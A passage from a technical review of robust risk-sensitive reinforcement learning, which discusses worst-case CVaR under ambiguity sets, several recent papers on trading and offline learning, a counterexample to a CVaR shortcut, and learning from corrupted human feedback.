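This formula has a geometric interpretation. Every distortion risk measure equals m + s · G · c, where G is the standard deviation of the weights and c is the correlation between the weights and the quantiles. With m and s fixed, the adversary can increase the risk only by raising c. If c is the cosine of an angle θ, a distance of ε lets the adversary reduce θ by φ, where 2s · sin(φ/2) = ε, but not below zero. For CVaR, G is √((1 − α)/α), so the highest possible value is the previous section's bound for a known mean and standard deviation. The table shows the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.1 for a standard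 normal cost.

| ε | Plain ball | Mean and standard deviation fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.34 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 4.92 | 3.00 |

Once ε is large enough, the last column depends only on the mean and the standard deviation, so the agent no longer distinguishes a cost with rare disasters from a normally distributed cost with the same mean and standard deviation.

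### Four functions to learn

The networks learn four functions: the policy, the distribution of Z, its mean and its worst-case risk. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in a market simulator, with some random exploration.
2. Train one network to predict the distribution of Z for each state and action, and another to predict its mean.
3. Find the quantile level u of each sampled cost, and replace the cost with q̃(u).
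4. Train the risk estimate on the altered costs.
5. Change the policy slightly to lower the estimated risk.

The fourth step needs a loss function whose average is smallest when the estimated risk is correct. Squared error has this property for the mean. No loss function has it for CVaR alone, but some have it for VaR and CVaR together, so the agent learns VaR and the difference between the two. Coache and Jaimungal prove that large enough networks can approximate the mean and the risk as closely as desired, but not that training will find such networks.

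### Eight stocks in a simulated market

Coache and Jaimungal fitted their simulator to daily prices of eight Nasdaq stocks from late September 2020 to December 2021. The agent rebalanced over 12 periods in six months and could not sell short. Without robustness, it held a mix of volatile stocks with high average returns and less volatile ones with lower returns. As ε increased, its portfolio moved towards equal weights and its profits fell.

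The agents were only mildly cautious. The paper's levels of 0.1 and 0.2 are the shares of best outcomes that CVaR leaves out, so the agents averaged over the worst 90% and 80%. At 90%, CVaR for a normally distributed cost is the mean plus 0.20 standard deviations, and the adversary can raise that multiple to at most 0.33. This does not explain why the agent would choose equal weights, since minimising the mean plus a third of a standard deviation generally leads to a different portfolio. Incomplete training may explain it, because a new policy network usually starts close to equal weights.

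Coache and Jaimungal report no results for a market that differs from the simulator, so their experiment shows how much performance is lost to robustness when the model is right, but not how much robustness helps when the model is wrong. They suggest choosing ε by designing a second market and picking the smallest ε that gives good results there while keeping the policy close to the best one for the original market.

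### Learning from a fixed record

An offline agent cannot try new actions, so it can't easily find its own errors. *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) applies the same kind of worst case to this setting and uses the data to set the size of the ball.

The method trains several networks, called critics, to predict the quantiles of the return. It takes the lowest mean and the highest standard deviation that any critic predicts. It then pools all the critics' predictions into one distribution and measures the largest distance between this pool and any single critic's distribution. Among the distributions that have the chosen mean and standard deviation and lie within that distance of the most pessimistic critic's, it finds the worst risk. The policy minimises this risk plus a penalty for departing from the actions in the dataset.

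There may be no distribution that meets all these conditions. Suppose one critic predicts normal returns with mean 10 and standard deviation 6, and another predicts normal returns with mean 8 and standard deviation 4. The method then looks for a distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 6. At α = 0.5 the second critic is the more pessimistic, so the distribution must be within a radius of about 1.6 of that critic's prediction. But any distribution with that mean and standard deviation is at least 2 away. In such cases the method uses the ordinary risk of the most pessimistic critic, so the extra protection disappears even though the critics disagree.

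Yoo and Woo tested the method on currency trading with a leverage of 100, using prices from February to December 2023. The table gives risk-adjusted profits (higher is better) under CVaR over the worst half of outcomes and under a measure by Shaun Wang that gives smoothly increasing weight to worse outcomes. Truncation discards the critics' highest estimates, and Fourier features help networks fit sharp changes.

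| Version | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Wang's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 154 | 750 |
| With truncation | 476 | 1,297 |
| With truncation and Fourier features | 454 ± 12 | 1,308 ± 90 |
| The same, with worst-case risk | 557 ± 173 | 1,640 ± 58 |

The worst-case step clearly helped under Wang's measure, but under CVaR its apparent gain of 103 was smaller than the spread of 173 across five training runs. Truncation alone accounted for most of the improvement under both measures, so much of the benefit came from correcting overoptimistic estimates.

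In stock trading with a leverage of 10, adding the worst-case step barely changed the CVaR score (31.2 with it, 30.9 without) and lowered average profit from 80.5 to 74.8. For a simulated drone in gusty wind, the step reduced the share of flights with collisions from 14.8% to 11.6% with CVaR and from 14.4% to 10.6% with Wang's measure. On 12 standard robot datasets, the method scored 68.6 on average. The best competitor, 1R2R, which draws next states from several learned models and applies one nested risk measure to all of them, scored 67.8.

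Yoo and Woo describe no test in which the market or the wind changed after data collection, so their results concern errors from limited data. Critics trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, in which case the radius is too small.

### A shortcut that fails after one step

Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, propose a much simpler way to combine the two kinds of protection. They consider static CVaR at level α when every transition may be up to K times as likely as in the nominal model, and argue that the worst-case value equals the ordinary static CVaR at level α/K, as it does in a single period.

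Two fair coin tosses are enough to refute this. Each heads costs 1, K = 2 and α = 1, so the objective is the expected cost. The worst kernel makes heads certain on both tosses, which gives an expected cost of 2. Under the nominal model, the worst half of runs consists of two heads (probability 1/4) and half of the runs with one heads (another 1/4). CVaR at level 1/2 is therefore

(1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2) = 1.5.

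The derivation multiplies the limits K and 1/α for a single transition, then treats K/α as the limit for a whole run. But an adversary that can double the probability of a transition at each of two steps can make a run four times as likely. The gap between the per-step and whole-run limits widens as runs get longer. If each of 100 steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1, an adversary that can double that probability at every step raises the expected total cost to 20, but the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/2 is only 12.4.

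The shortcut can also overstate the danger. Suppose a run reaches state A or B with equal probability. B always costs 5, while A costs 10 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, the adversary can raise that 1/4 to 1/2, so both states have a worst expected cost of 5, and so does the run. The shortcut gives 6.25, the CVaR at level 1/2, because the worst half of runs consists of all the 10s (probability 1/8) and enough 5s to fill the rest (probability 3/8). Since the shortcut can err in either direction, a planner cannot use it even as a bound.

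A second problem is that Ni and Lai's algorithm uses the risk-level step that Hau and colleagues refuted, so it may return the wrong policy even for ordinary CVaR. For limits that vary by state and action, Ni and Lai define a new measure, NCVaR, and optimize it with the same kind of step. When a limit exceeds 1, this step can also raise the risk level above 1, where the value table has no entries.

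Ni and Lai used the obstacle map of Chow and colleagues with α = 0.48 and K = 2, so their program minimised CVaR at level 0.24. They report that the computed path became longer and passed closer to obstacles, and that the computed costs rose. They did not test this path by moving the obstacles or changing the probability of a random move, so the results do not show whether it is safer when the map is wrong.

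Ni's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures* (2025), repeats the general claim that risk-sensitive learning methods can solve the robust problem. A 2026 paper by Ni and Lai, covered below, uses a planning method that tracks rewards instead of risk levels, and cites the 2024 paper only for the dual form of CVaR.

With reward tracking, the planner can also solve the robust problem by using the robust Bellman equation, instead of the ordinary one, to find the expected cost above each threshold. This gives the correct worst-case CVaR if the set of probabilities for each state and action is convex and the adversary may use the whole history. The level α and K remain separate because α enters only through the threshold formula and K only through the set of kernels.

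### When some of the feedback is false

A model can also be wrong about what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an agent learns its reward function from people's comparisons of different runs. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that compares each new run with one fixed reference run. An adversary sees the honest answer to each comparison and may flip it, up to C times in N runs. The objective is the static CVaR of the return.

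A false answer does the most damage when it concerns a kind of run the agent has little information about. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, setting the weight before the answer arrives. This limits the effect of each false answer, so the agent can widen its confidence region for the reward function by a fixed amount for each one.

The agent then plans with the most favourable reward function in the region, which encourages it to explore. A standard robust method would use the least favourable one. "Robust" here means only that false answers do not ruin the learning.

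Ni and Lai bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best possible CVaR over all N runs. With known transition probabilities and a reward that is linear in d features, it is at most of the order

(d/κ) · √(N/α) + dC/(κα),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. The constant κ measures how strongly a difference in reward affects people's answers. At α = 0.2, caution multiplies the ordinary learning cost by about 2.2 and the cost of each flip by 5. The weights in CVaR's dual form explain the difference. They average 1, which limits the effect of errors spread over many runs, but a single run in the tail can have a weight of 1/α. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term that grows in proportion to 1/α.

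The tests used a small artificial problem with nine possible policies, four outcomes and simulated answers. With α = 0.2, 6,000 runs and 20 flips, regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that gave every comparison full weight. When the agent also had to learn the transition probabilities, regret was 3,559 to 3,630, compared with 5,943 to 6,026 for the full-weight version.

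A third version that did not account for false answers sometimes had even lower regret, because its smaller confidence region led to less exploration. However, with 80 flips its region failed to contain the true reward function throughout training in all ten trials. The weighted method kept its guarantee, but it needs a valid upper limit on the number of false answers, and a real user may not have such a limit.

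### Counting the same danger twice

The bet from the first section, which pays 10 or loses 20, shows how caution and an ambiguity set can duplicate each other. Suppose a risk-neutral person fears that the loss may be twice as likely as the nominal 5%. The worst-case mean is 7, so the bet is better than the safe 5. CVaR at α = 0.5 without an ambiguity set also gives 7. Using both is equivalent to using CVaR at α = 0.25 alone, which gives 4, so the person refuses the bet even though its mean is above 5 in the feared case.

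For someone else, 4 may be the right value. A person who would average over the worst half of outcomes even when throwing a fair die is averse to bad luck itself. If this person also fears that the loss is twice as likely as modeled, the worst-case CVaR is 4, and refusing the bet makes sense. Using the worst case counts distrust of the model twice only if that distrust was already the reason for setting α below 1.

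The nominal distribution may already include the model error. When a designer pools runs from many simulators, as with the hopping robot, the worst tenth contains many runs from unfavourable simulators. An ambiguity set that covers the same range of masses and frictions then protects a second time against a danger that the CVaR already accounts for. Yoo and Woo's method has a similar overlap, because disagreement between critics lowers the mean, raises the standard deviation and enlarges the radius.

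Under nested measures, any overlap gets worse over several steps. Moghimi and Ku note in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* that these measures assume a worst case can occur at every step. The table uses the earlier example of ten independent steps, each of which costs 1 with a nominal probability of 0.1. In the second column, the adversary may double that probability at every step.

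| Objective | Nominal model | Probability up to doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 2 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.97 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Nested CVaR under the nominal model gives the same value as the expected cost with doubled probabilities, since α = 0.5 also allows a doubling at every step. Adding the ambiguity set to nested CVaR therefore means planning for a probability of 0.4 at every step. Static CVaR adds less, because its allowance for bad luck covers the whole run rather than each step.

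### Setting the two separately

One way to avoid duplication is to choose α for a gamble with known odds, then use the data to determine the ambiguity set. Suppose a person chooses α = 0.5 and then sees 5 losses in 100 trials of the bet. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss probability is about 10.2%, and the worst-case CVaR is 3.9, so the person takes the safe 5. After 50 losses in 1,000 trials, the limit is about 6.3% and the worst-case CVaR is 6.2, so the person takes the bet. The extra data reduced the person's caution about model error without changing their attitude to luck. If the person expects conditions to change, the set needs an extra allowance that does not shrink with more data.

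The ambiguity set must also affect decisions when the trader is risk-neutral. In Coache and Jaimungal's agent it does not, because at α = 1 their first ball adds the same constant to every policy's cost and their second fixes the mean. A risk-neutral trader who distrusts the model needs a set of transition kernels, a ball around the assets' returns, or the separate measures for outcomes and models that Han and colleagues use.

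A designer can test whether the two protections overlap by training four agents, one with neither protection, two with one protection each, and one with both. Testing them in markets not used to choose α or ε would show whether adding the second protection improves results or only makes the agent trade less profitably. Coache and Jaimungal varied ε only for agents that were already cautious, and Yoo and Woo likewise removed the worst-case step but kept the risk measure.
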